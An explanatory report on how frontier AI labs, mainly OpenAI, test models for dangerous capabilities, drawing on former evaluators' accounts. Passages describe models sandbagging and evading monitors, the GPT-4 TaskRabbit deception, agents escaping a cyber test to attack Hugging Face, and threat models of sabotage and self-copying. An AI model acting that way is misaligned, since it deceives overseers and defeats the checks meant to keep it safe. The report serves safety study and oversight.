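# Insider accounts of safety standards at frontier AI labs, and the role of former dangerous-capability evaluators

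## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and who are the insiders?

The companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could cause mass harm, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. They also write the rules on what happens after a worrying result. Most of this work is private, and each company largely decides how much to publish. Much of what the public knows therefore comes from people who ran the tests, drafted the rules or wrote the safety reports, and talked about it after leaving. Most of their accounts concern OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and a smaller number concern rivals such as Anthropic.

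### The basic terms

A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the standard examples. The boundary of the frontier is less settled. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) counted a model as frontier if it was close to, or exceeded, the average capabilities of the best existing models and also differed from other models in scale, design or the resulting mix of abilities. The paper's 21 authors included staff of all three companies, so it is a fair guide to how people at the labs then thought about the subject. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability and sets no minimum for model size or the computing power used in training. The frontier therefore moves as models improve. GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship in 2023, was on it then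 but is now far behind.

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* is a test of whether a model could cause severe harm or seriously help someone else cause it. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, for instance, testers checked whether the model could buy certain chemical compounds. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine abilities worth testing for, among them cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and "self-proliferation", a model's ability to break out of its environment, earn money, buy computing power and use it to run more AI systems. They were concerned with harms on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The main labs now track a shorter list, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists its items as cyber risk, biological risk and the automation of AI research.

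These tests measure only what a model can do. Shevlane and colleagues left the separate question of whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully to what they called alignment evaluations. They proposed a blunt rule for acting on capability results without waiting for alignment results: treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends of its own. A low score is not conclusive either, since the testers may have failed to draw out what the model can do. Researchers call this drawing out *elicitation*, and much of the technical argument about these tests is over how hard the labs try at it.

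A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, stated in advance, at which a lab says it will require stronger safeguards or stop. For example, the threshold could be the point at which a model could meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon. *Safeguards* are measures that keep a capable model from causing harm, such as refusals, monitoring and protection against theft of the model. A simple example is a filter that blocks requests for help with growing a pathogen.

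In practice, test results don't determine safeguards as mechanically as the definitions suggest. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The tests had not shown that the models could do this, and acting on such inconclusive results leaves a good deal to the judgement of whoever reads them.

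A *safety framework* is a lab's published policy that links capability thresholds to required safeguards and names who decides. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. They describe most risk-management efforts as still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of the practices law.

The documents differ more than their shared name implies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports a 2025 comparison of twelve published policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, eight set conditions for halting development, and nine had requirements on how often to test. All twelve had some accountability mechanism. Since three policies had no capability thresholds, someone who knows only that a lab "has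 a framework" knows little about what it contains.

A *system card* is the safety report, including evaluation results, that a lab publishes with a model. OpenAI publishes one with each major launch. Most outsiders learn about the testing only from this report, which the lab writes itself.

*Internal deployment* is a lab's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. For example, its engineers might write code with a model that customers cannot yet buy. Shevlane and colleagues suggested in 2023 that models might need testing before internal deployment as well as before release, because a coding assistant with dangerous capabilities might insert subtle vulnerabilities into the lab's own software. Outsiders are likely to know least about this stage, since labs normally publish a system card when they release a model.

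### How the testing began, 2022–2023

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked in OpenAI's governance division from 2022 to 2024, recalled 2022 as the time "when our team was getting the ball rolling" on testing for dangerous capabilities. He wrote this in a comment on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers write, under a post by his former colleague Steven Adler, *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. He said he had told the others that the effort would be worse than useless unless fine-tuning (extra training of the model, used here to see how far it can be pushed) eventually became an important part of it. By his account, they agreed that it would and settled on weaker techniques for the time being.

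This account is one man's memory, written almost three years later in a forum comment that does not name the other members of the team, but documents from the period fit it. In their acknowledgements, Shevlane and colleagues thank the participants of a one-day workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations in February 2023 and name Adler, Anne le Roux and Jade Leung as its organisers. Leung and Kokotajlo both signed the paper for OpenAI. People from OpenAI were clearly organising work on these evaluations by the start of 2023.

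It is harder to say whether they were the first anywhere. The paper's lead author worked at Google DeepMind, which by then had its own projects on manipulation. One was a game called "Make-me-say", in which the model has to get an unsuspecting human partner to say a particular word.

Outside testing began around the same time. ARC Evals, the evaluations team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and the forerunner of METR, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's model Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. While testing GPT-4, it had the model write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. Shevlane and colleagues cite the episode as a warning that a badly managed test for self-proliferation could itself let a model spread.

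Evaluation methods at the time were improvised. *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023) describes an evaluation as largely picking an undesirable behaviour and then trying qualitative, custom-made techniques to see if the model would produce it. The paper calls these methods early and lacking in many desirable features. One desirable feature it lists is close to the whole purpose of an evaluation, namely that a result should strongly indicate whether the model has the capability.

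Mint's *'Things to move fast'* reports that OpenAI announced a Preparedness team in 2023 under Aleksander Madry of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The first written frameworks, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and then OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, appeared late that year.

The 2023 paper gives a practical reason for labs to do so much of the testing themselves. Internal researchers know the model's design and have deeper access to it than anyone working through a public interface, so Shevlane and colleagues saw no substitute for internal evaluation. As a check, they suggested an evaluation group that would be independent of the teams building the models and report directly to the organisation's leaders. They also wanted outside auditors, but conceded that hardly any existed yet. The same access makes former testers valuable as witnesses, because they know things that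 an outsider with an ordinary account cannot find out.

### What each insider was placed to see

In this report, an insider account is a statement about what happened inside a lab that rests at least partly on first-hand knowledge. How much the insider knows first-hand depends on their job and also on their dates of employment, which readers tend to overlook.

Adler is the best-known former tester. He spent four years at OpenAI and, in his own words on the Roots of Progress Institute's page *Steven Adler*, led "teams like our dangerous capability evaluations". According to MATS's page *Steven Adler*, a biography from a research-training programme, he first led his team's evaluations for dangerous capabilities and for the ability to do useful AI research, then moved to personhood credentials, which let people prove online that they are real without giving up their privacy. His departure became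 public in January 2025, when Nolan (2025) reported it for Fortune. His direct knowledge of the testing is therefore detailed but probably ends some time before he left, and he writes about the models of 2025 and 2026 as a well-informed outsider. Both biographies presumably come from Adler himself, but the workshop of February 2023 is slight independent evidence that he had a leading role in the work.

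David Robinson saw a different stage of the process, and much more recently. He resigned from OpenAI in the days before October 3, 2026, after three and a half years there, so he joined in about the spring of 2023, early enough for the first Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes him as the leader of transparency work on the safety team. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he helped draft the framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as saying he "led the writing" of the reports, though some coverage says he wrote them alone. In that position, he should know what the testers handed over and what reached the public, but he may have had to rely on colleagues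 to know whether a given test was well run.

Kokotajlo worked in governance, which concerns the policies and institutions around AI more than the models. He has been fairly open about the limits of his knowledge. When he spoke to Fortune (2024) about how power shifted at the top of OpenAI around the November 2023 leadership crisis, he said he had no access to what was going on behind the scenes.

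Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act in accordance with human goals, which is a different task from measuring what the systems could do in the wrong hands. Jan Leike was OpenAI's head of alignment until he resigned in May 2024 (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever ran the "superalignment" team, which dealt with future systems more capable than people, so he was senior enough to argue over priorities directly with the company's leaders. William Saunders did alignment research at a lower level. Both can speak at first hand about how the company treated alignment research, but their evidence on dangerous-capability tests is likely to be weaker.

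Helen Toner was a board member of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit, never an employee. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned within days, and most of the old board then left, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts. Directors see what management chooses to report to them, and they are among the very few people who can say what it left out.

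| Name | Lab | Role | Years | Direct knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steven Adler | OpenAI | Led dangerous-capability evaluations; later led research on personhood credentials | Four years; departure public in January 2025 | Design and running of tests, up to his change of job |
| David Robinson | OpenAI | Led transparency work on the safety team | Three and a half years, to autumn 2026 | Drafting of the Preparedness Framework; safety reports for 12 launches |
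| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Governance researcher | 2022–2024 | Early testing agenda; governance work |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | Head of alignment; co-led the superalignment team | To May 2024 | Alignment research; dealings with leadership about it |
| William Saunders | OpenAI | Alignment researcher | 2021–2024 | Alignment research |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI | Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness | Over six years, to October 2024 | Internal advice on preparing for more capable systems |
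| Helen Toner | OpenAI | Board member | 2021–2023 | Board decisions; management's reports to the board |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | Senior safety researcher | To February 2026 | Safety research |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | Researcher | To September 2026 | Research at the company |

The "AGI" in Brundage's job title stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, reported that OpenAI disbanded his team as he left.

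Some careers, such as Geoffrey Irving's, do not fit neatly into a table like this. He worked at OpenAI and was later chief scientist of the British government's AI safety institute, so he has known the labs both as an employee and from government. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* mentions him alongside Coxon.

Not everyone who leaves gives an account, so it would be a mistake to read a departure as testimony. Sutskever resigned in the same month as Leike, but by January 2025 he had not publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety, as Nolan noted.

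### The forms an account can take

Readers can check some kinds of account far more easily than others. Anyone can look up the name and job history of someone who signs an essay, and the lab can respond, but there is often only the author's word for events inside the company. Robinson published a signed essay in The Atlantic, and Adler wrote one for The New York Times in September 2026, with a Spanish version titled *Trabajé en seguridad en OpenAI*. Resignation letters and social media posts are much the same kind of evidence, but without an editor. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) noted that the letter Sharma posted on X ran to two pages and had footnotes.

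Testimony to a legislature puts the witness on the record, where a deliberate falsehood can be a crime and members can ask follow-up questions. Saunders and Toner both testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024. A court filing receives the most hostile scrutiny, because the other side has every reason to contest it and a judge can order the production of documents, though lawyers write filings to win.

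Readers of an anonymous quotation cannot check even the speaker's job and have to trust that the reporter did. A leaked document can be stronger evidence than any recollection if the full text is available and the lab accepts it as genuine. If only a few lines are quoted, readers cannot tell what the rest contained. Journalists often combine anonymous quotations and leaked documents. For example, a New Yorker report on OpenAI, which Tech Brew summarised in April 2026, drew on both unnamed insiders and internal memos.

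## How does a lab test a model for dangerous capabilities?

To test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, a lab gives it tasks that resemble parts of the work, because letting someone try to build one would be unsafe. Testers score the model's answers and judge from the scores whether it could help with the real thing. Their conclusion can depend on which version of the model they test and how hard they try to draw out its abilities.

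### From a harm scenario to a set of tasks

A lab starts with a harm scenario, which labs call a threat model, that specifies who would do the harm and what they would need from the model. The biological scenario in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) involves a "novice" who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field. OpenAI tracks only scenarios that could end in severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

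A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it can give that novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. Help is "counterfactual" only if the novice couldn't have got it from a 2021 search engine. The definition doesn't specify how much help is meaningful, and no automated test measures that directly.

Testers therefore use proxy tasks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes several that OpenAI was using in August 2025. One, ProtocolQA, tests whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory protocol, and another AI model marks the short written answers. The testers block certain websites so that a model with a browser can't look up the protocol. For TroubleshootingBench, a newer test built to avoid that problem, biologists with PhDs wrote out procedures that they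 had carried out themselves and that do not appear online. After a quality check, OpenAI kept 52 of these, with three questions on each.

Finding a mistake in an ordinary lab procedure is harmless in itself, but evaluators reason that a novice would get stuck on such mistakes, so a model that can spot them removes an obstacle. Other obstacles may remain, such as obtaining materials or doing delicate work by hand, so a high score is only suggestive evidence of danger. For stronger evidence, OpenAI's framework provides for "deep dives", which can include studies in a real laboratory and red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model.

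### Choosing the version to test

A model keeps changing until its release, so testers work on a *checkpoint*, a saved copy from some point in its development. Testing an early checkpoint leaves more time to act on the results, but the released model may be more capable. A former technical employee said testing checkpoints is bad practice, according to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report on shrinking testing periods. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Wallace and colleagues also used a near-final checkpoint, and they caution that their numbers are not exactly comparable with those for the released model.

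Refusals can distort a result far more than a slightly old checkpoint. Labs train their models to decline dangerous requests, and a model that declines scores zero even if it could answer correctly. On a biology test called Gryphon Free Response, for example, the released version of OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120b scored about 0% because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers trained it not to refuse and gave it additional training in biology, it scored above the approximate expert score of 20%.

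Researchers use the term "helpful-only" for a version of a model that complies with every request. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires something close to this for capability tests, a version with a negligible rate of safety refusals.

### Elicitation: a worked example

Even a model that never refuses may fail a task it could do with better instructions, better tools or more tries. Suppose, for example, that a lab has 100 hacking tasks and has decided in advance that a model reaches the threshold if it solves 50% of them.

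| How the testers run the model (invented figures) | Tasks solved | Verdict at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Good prompts, one attempt | 30% | Below |
| Tools and ten attempts per task | 45% | Below |
| Task-specific fine-tuning | 60% | Above |

All three results could be honest. A lab that stopped after ten attempts would report that the model was below the threshold, while a lab that went on to fine-tune it would report that it was above. The middle result is also too close to the threshold to be conclusive, because a score of 45% on 100 tasks has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

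But fine-tuning can also overstate a model's abilities. If the training tasks are too similar to the test, the model may learn the test without gaining much general skill. Testers guard against this by holding some tasks back from training. Wallace and colleagues trained their model on easier hacking puzzles and kept the professional-level ones for the final evaluation.

Repeated attempts usually help less than simple probability would suggest. If a model had a 30% chance of solving every task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The invented model reaches only 45%. This kind of gap appears when a model solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never, so extra attempts at the hard ones rarely help.

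Real figures show the same pattern. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a secondary summary of the company's launch figures. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If all the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, Sol would have reached about 96% within four attempts. Sol would have exceeded a 60% threshold with four attempts but not with one.

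The realistic number of attempts depends on the harm scenario. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would need 367 tries per task to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. Someone privately searching open-source code for weaknesses might be able to make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably attract attention long before the 367th.

### Human baselines and the verdict

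A model's score means little without something to compare it with, so testers often give the same questions to people. On ProtocolQA, OpenAI's baseline is 54%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. For TroubleshootingBench, 12 experts with PhDs each worked independently on one question from each protocol. Wallace and colleagues had no human baseline for cyber tests and relied on their expectation that a professional could solve most of the tasks.

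Experts may not be the right comparison, because the High threshold in biology concerns how much a model helps a novice. A model that does worse than a good biologist could still help a novice a great deal, and one that beats biologists at written questions could be little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. A trial that gave some novices access to the model and others only the internet would measure that help more directly, though it would take longer and cost more.

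The verdict involves a good deal of discretion. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but under its 2025 framework the finding also depends on a holistic judgement of all the evidence. The testers send their report to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper study.

Outsiders have had trouble reconstructing these judgements. METR (2025) noted that OpenAI's o3 model beat the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA, and that OpenAI still classed it as below High. METR asked for clear criteria. OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them or its reasons for choosing them. Setting thresholds in advance is good practice because it stops a lab from changing them after seeing the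 scores, but when the thresholds are secret, outsiders have to trust the lab that it did not change them.

OpenAI has a second, higher threshold for cyber capabilities, called Critical. Before Astra's launch, the company said a model would reach this threshold if it could do either of two things. It could find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is the company's first model to reach this level.

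No single benchmark could have settled the matter. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so that test can't show how far the model's ability exceeds it. On ExploitGym, noze gives Astra's score as only 42.4%. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI combined such benchmarks with assessments led by experts. In one of these, Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities and used them to break out of a browser's sandbox and run commands on the underlying computer. That result is much closer to the wording of the Critical threshold than a benchmark score is.

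The top cyber scores came from a version of Astra without the public product's safeguards, as noze points out. That is the right version for measuring what the model can do, but ordinary customers would not get the same results.

### Adler's case for testing fine-tuned versions

Steven Adler, who formerly led OpenAI's dangerous-capability evaluations, raised a concern about the last row of the invented table. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, he argued in 2025 that labs were not testing versions specially trained to show how far a model could go at, say, designing a new bioweapon. He thought this led them to underestimate the risks.

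According to Adler, only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company said it would test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no safeguards in place, and would repeat its evaluations whenever the effective computing power behind a model had more than doubled. Adler called this vision "truly laudable", but after reading the public reports, he could not tell whether OpenAI was keeping its promise.

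His finding covers only published evidence, so OpenAI could have run the tests without reporting them. But according to The Decoder's summary of the Financial Times report, OpenAI had done this kind of testing only on older, less capable models. In the safety report for o3-mini, a model released in early 2025, the company mentioned only that the older GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning.

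In his comment under Adler's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he was "a bit surprised and sad" that fine-tuning was still not the norm. He had warned in 2022 that tests without it would be "worse than useless". He doesn't explain why, but presumably he meant that a low score from a weak test reassures people who would otherwise have stayed cautious. Whether he was right depends on how people use the results, since a lab that treats a low score as provisional still learns something from it.

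Another commenter objected that the most capable version of a model does not exist yet on release day. Outside developers build scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, and this can raise its abilities for months after release. Someone replying agreed but added that companies sometimes have specialised versions in-house and do not seem to test those either. This narrower complaint is hard to answer, because the lab could test those versions without building anything new.

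OpenAI's rules have since become less demanding. The 2025 framework mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what testers should do if the company plans to release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. For other models, testers are to match what an attacker with ordinary access could achieve, using the best available scaffolding and a version that hardly ever refuses. The reasoning is that an outsider can't freely retrain a model that stays on OpenAI's servers. This reasoning is weaker if someone steals the weights, or if the company sells a service that lets customers fine-tune the model, since researchers have repeatedly got around the filters on such services.

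### The replies: cost, margins and a worst-case study

Cost is the most practical objection to Adler's proposal. A fine-tuned test needs custom data, outside experts and a separate training run for each kind of harm. OpenAI also explains in its 2025 framework that it now releases models more often and needs evaluations that can keep pace, which favours automated ones. Fine-tuned tests are expensive, but probably not prohibitively so for a company that can afford to train frontier models. In the worst case Wallace and colleagues considered, the attacker had a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

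A better reply is that weaker methods are good enough when a model is far below the threshold. If it solves 5% of the tasks with good tools and many attempts, fine-tuning is unlikely to take it past 50%. OpenAI's framework uses this reasoning to let the Safety Advisory Group stop there when automated test results fall below their indicative thresholds. The argument works only if the remaining gap is larger than the gain from fine-tuning, and a lab can't estimate that gain unless it has recently fine-tuned a comparable model. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in the real world.

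In August 2025, OpenAI published a test of this kind. It was about to release gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain and which OpenAI could not take back if they proved dangerous. Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. They first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and largely preserved its other abilities. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

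In biology, scores rose substantially on many tests, but the resulting model still did worse than o3 on all but one of the internal benchmarks, where it led by one point. It also still fell short of the experts at debugging protocols. On external tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3.

Cyber training improved the models very little. Scores on the professional-level puzzles changed by no more than the margin of error, and every model scored 0% in simulated networks unless the testers gave it hints. Most failures came from poor general habits, such as managing time badly and giving up too early, which the narrow cyber training did not fix. Other methods of drawing out ability raised scores by at most four percentage points.

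These results partly support OpenAI's position. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser, and the 2025 framework already calls for few refusals and good tools in ordinary tests. If the same held for every model, full task-specific fine-tuning would add little. But the study covers only one model from mid-2025, and the researchers admit that they used little training data and simple scaffolding, so they may have missed some of the model's ability.

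The comparison with o3 is a further weakness. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss was below High partly because it was generally weaker than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High. They used a helpful-only version of o3 but did not give it the biology training that gpt-oss received. If o3 is more capable than its testing showed, the comparison offers less reassurance about gpt-oss.

METR reviewed the method before the release, under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. It made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. METR considered five of its six most urgent requests fully met, including one for training data closer to ProtocolQA. The exception was the request for clear criteria. Wallace and colleagues thank David Robinson, who led OpenAI's transparency work, among others, for feedback.

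The study shows that OpenAI can do what Adler asked for, and did so for a model whose weights it was giving away, but not that it does the same for its closed flagship models. Whether it does makes no difference to Astra's cyber rating, because weak elicitation can only make a model look less capable than it is, and OpenAI has already placed Astra in the top category. Thorough elicitation still matters whenever a lab reports that a model is below a threshold.

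Readers often can't check how hard a lab tried to elicit the model's capabilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent safety reports on chemical and biological risks and found that detailed lists of elicitation conditions were among the less developed items in all of them. Without such a list, a reader can't tell which row of the invented table a published score belongs to.

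### Scores with and without safeguards

A lab that also wants to know how well its safeguards work has to test the model twice. A *pre-mitigation* evaluation measures what the model can do without safeguards. A *post-mitigation* evaluation measures what a user can get from it with refusals and filters in place. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI committed to scoring both and made release depend on the post-mitigation score.

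Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, looked at what labs were publishing. The researchers, who work at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, concluded that companies rarely evaluated both versions:

| Lab | Model reports examined | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 | Reported in detail | Reported in detail |
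| Anthropic | Claude 3 and 3.5 | Reported for a "low-refusal" version, without a precise definition | Not reported |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 | Not reported | Reported, without specific refusal rates |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 | One sentence on chemical and biological risk; version unclear | Same sentence; version unclear |
| Alibaba | Qwen-2 | Not reported | Cursory |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | Not reported | Not reported |

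The table is a baseline drawn from 2024 reports and may not describe the labs' current practice. A related problem was that outside evaluators mostly tested the finished product through its public interface, possibly because the labs would not give them any other access.

Bowen and colleagues then ran an experiment on four models to show how having both numbers helps a reader. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated capability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were mild enough for the models to answer. To test the safeguards, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that an automatic filter classed as unsafe. A separate AI grader judged whether each model complied.

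| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had about the same knowledge, but GPT-4o was far more likely to share it. If a regulator decided that 60% accuracy was too high, GPT-4o would need better safeguards before any release, while o1 would mainly need measures to protect its weights and prevent malicious fine-tuning. If the limit were 80%, all four models would be acceptable, although GPT-4o's weak refusals would still be a bad sign for its successors.

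Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment illustrates the argument better than it measures the models. With 39 requests, a compliance rate of 10–15% amounts to only four to six answers. GPT-4o wrote the requests and was also one of the models tested, which could have affected its result.

One objection is that a lab needs only one good reason to think a model is safe. If the model can't do anything dangerous, its refusals hardly matter, and if its refusals are reliable, perhaps its hidden abilities don't matter either. Bowen and colleagues reply that the lab will have to rely on those refusals later, when its models are more capable, and should know beforehand whether they work. The argument from reliable refusals is weaker still, because people keep finding new ways around refusals. Another worry is that a helpful-only version is dangerous to create and could be stolen. Bowen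 and colleagues think strict access controls can deal with this.

By 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its layers of protection separately. For the Astra system card, it measured resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) on the model alone, without the filters added to the public product. This shows how much of the protection comes from the model's training and how much a user would gain by defeating the filters.

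### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods assume that a model performs in a test roughly as it would elsewhere. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, undermines that assumption. An aware model could behave unusually well during the test. It could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

Test awareness is now common enough to affect how one reads the results. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of it in 41.1% of Astra samples when the model was reasoning at high effort, according to the news site Forkast. A model can notice a test and still do the task normally, so this figure is not a rate of cheating. In its system card, OpenAI distinguishes "metagaming", which is reasoning about how graders or monitors will treat an answer, from "oversight gaming", which is acting on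 that reasoning in a way that undermines the result.

OpenAI measures metagaming by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, so it can count only metagaming that the model writes down. OpenAI reports that Astra controls this reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. In tests where the company pushed the model to evade its monitors, Astra could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without detection.

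Those tests show what the model can do when instructed, which is weaker evidence than unprompted sandbagging would be. OpenAI found that Astra behaved better overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Six days after publishing the card, however, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and listed evaluation awareness among the reasons for caution.

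Sandbagging is mainly a problem for findings that a model is *not* dangerous. A model can hide an ability but can't fake a working exploit, so sandbagging doesn't cast doubt on Astra's Critical rating. For lower ratings, testers following OpenAI's 2025 framework can either find a form of elicitation that overcomes the sandbagging or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's true ability. Both seem difficult in practice, because testers would first have to suspect that the model was sandbagging.

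### Danger before release

Even an excellent test can come too late if a lab waits until just before public release to run it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues against treating a model as safe until the public gets it. A powerful AI model can endanger people who have never used it, even while it is still inside the company. Testing before sale makes sense for products like cars and toys, which mainly endanger the customer.

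A test just before release can't prevent harm that happens earlier, and METR describes several ways a model could lead to such harm. Thieves could copy the weights as soon as they exist. Employees could misuse a model that nobody outside the lab knows about. The model could also pursue goals its developers never intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to other computers, and it might do this during training.

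METR considers tests before release necessary, but it also asks labs to test at least before widespread internal use, to forecast what the next model will be able to do, and to secure the weights before building anything more powerful. It also calls for much stronger whistleblower protections, because employees may be the only people who know what a lab is doing with an unreleased model.

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to evaluate models before, during and after training. The 2025 version applies to significant agents that the company uses only internally, if they represent a substantial advance in capability. It also requires safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level.

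Practice changed more visibly in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped from a cyber test in July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In the Astra system card, OpenAI describes encrypted checkpoints, monitoring of all work in which the model uses tools, and a period of restricted use before Astra became more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. The model also had to pass alignment evaluations before internal use. These check how a model tends to behave, so they add to the earlier capability tests that METR asked for but don't replace them. Neither kind of test would have been enough in July, because the harm began during an evaluation, so the new controls also cover training and testing.

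## Who sets the safety standard, and who can overrule it?

The people who test OpenAI's models report to an internal committee, which makes a recommendation. The chief executive or someone he designates then decides what to release, and the board can reverse that decision. OpenAI also writes the standard they all apply, and its leadership can change it. Other frontier labs have broadly similar arrangements, but most of their published policies are vague about who has final authority.

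### From test result to launch at OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI applies these levels in three areas:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without human help |
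| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and keeps this up for several months |

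A model rated High needs strong security during development and, for biology and cyber, safeguards against misuse before release. A model rated Critical needs the safeguards during development, but OpenAI had not specified any for that level in 2025. Its policy for all three areas was to halt further development until it had.

When a new model scores well on the automated biology tests, the testers compile the results, along with anything that might affect how to read them, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. If the group finds that the model has reached the High threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. That report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm in the planned release, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the risk that remains.

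For misuse, a lab can argue that the model reliably refuses harmful requests, that monitoring will catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, 2026 relied heavily on restricted access. Refusals can offer only limited protection in a product built to find and exploit flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company gave the model to a small group of vetted customers for work such as penetration testing, which is attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

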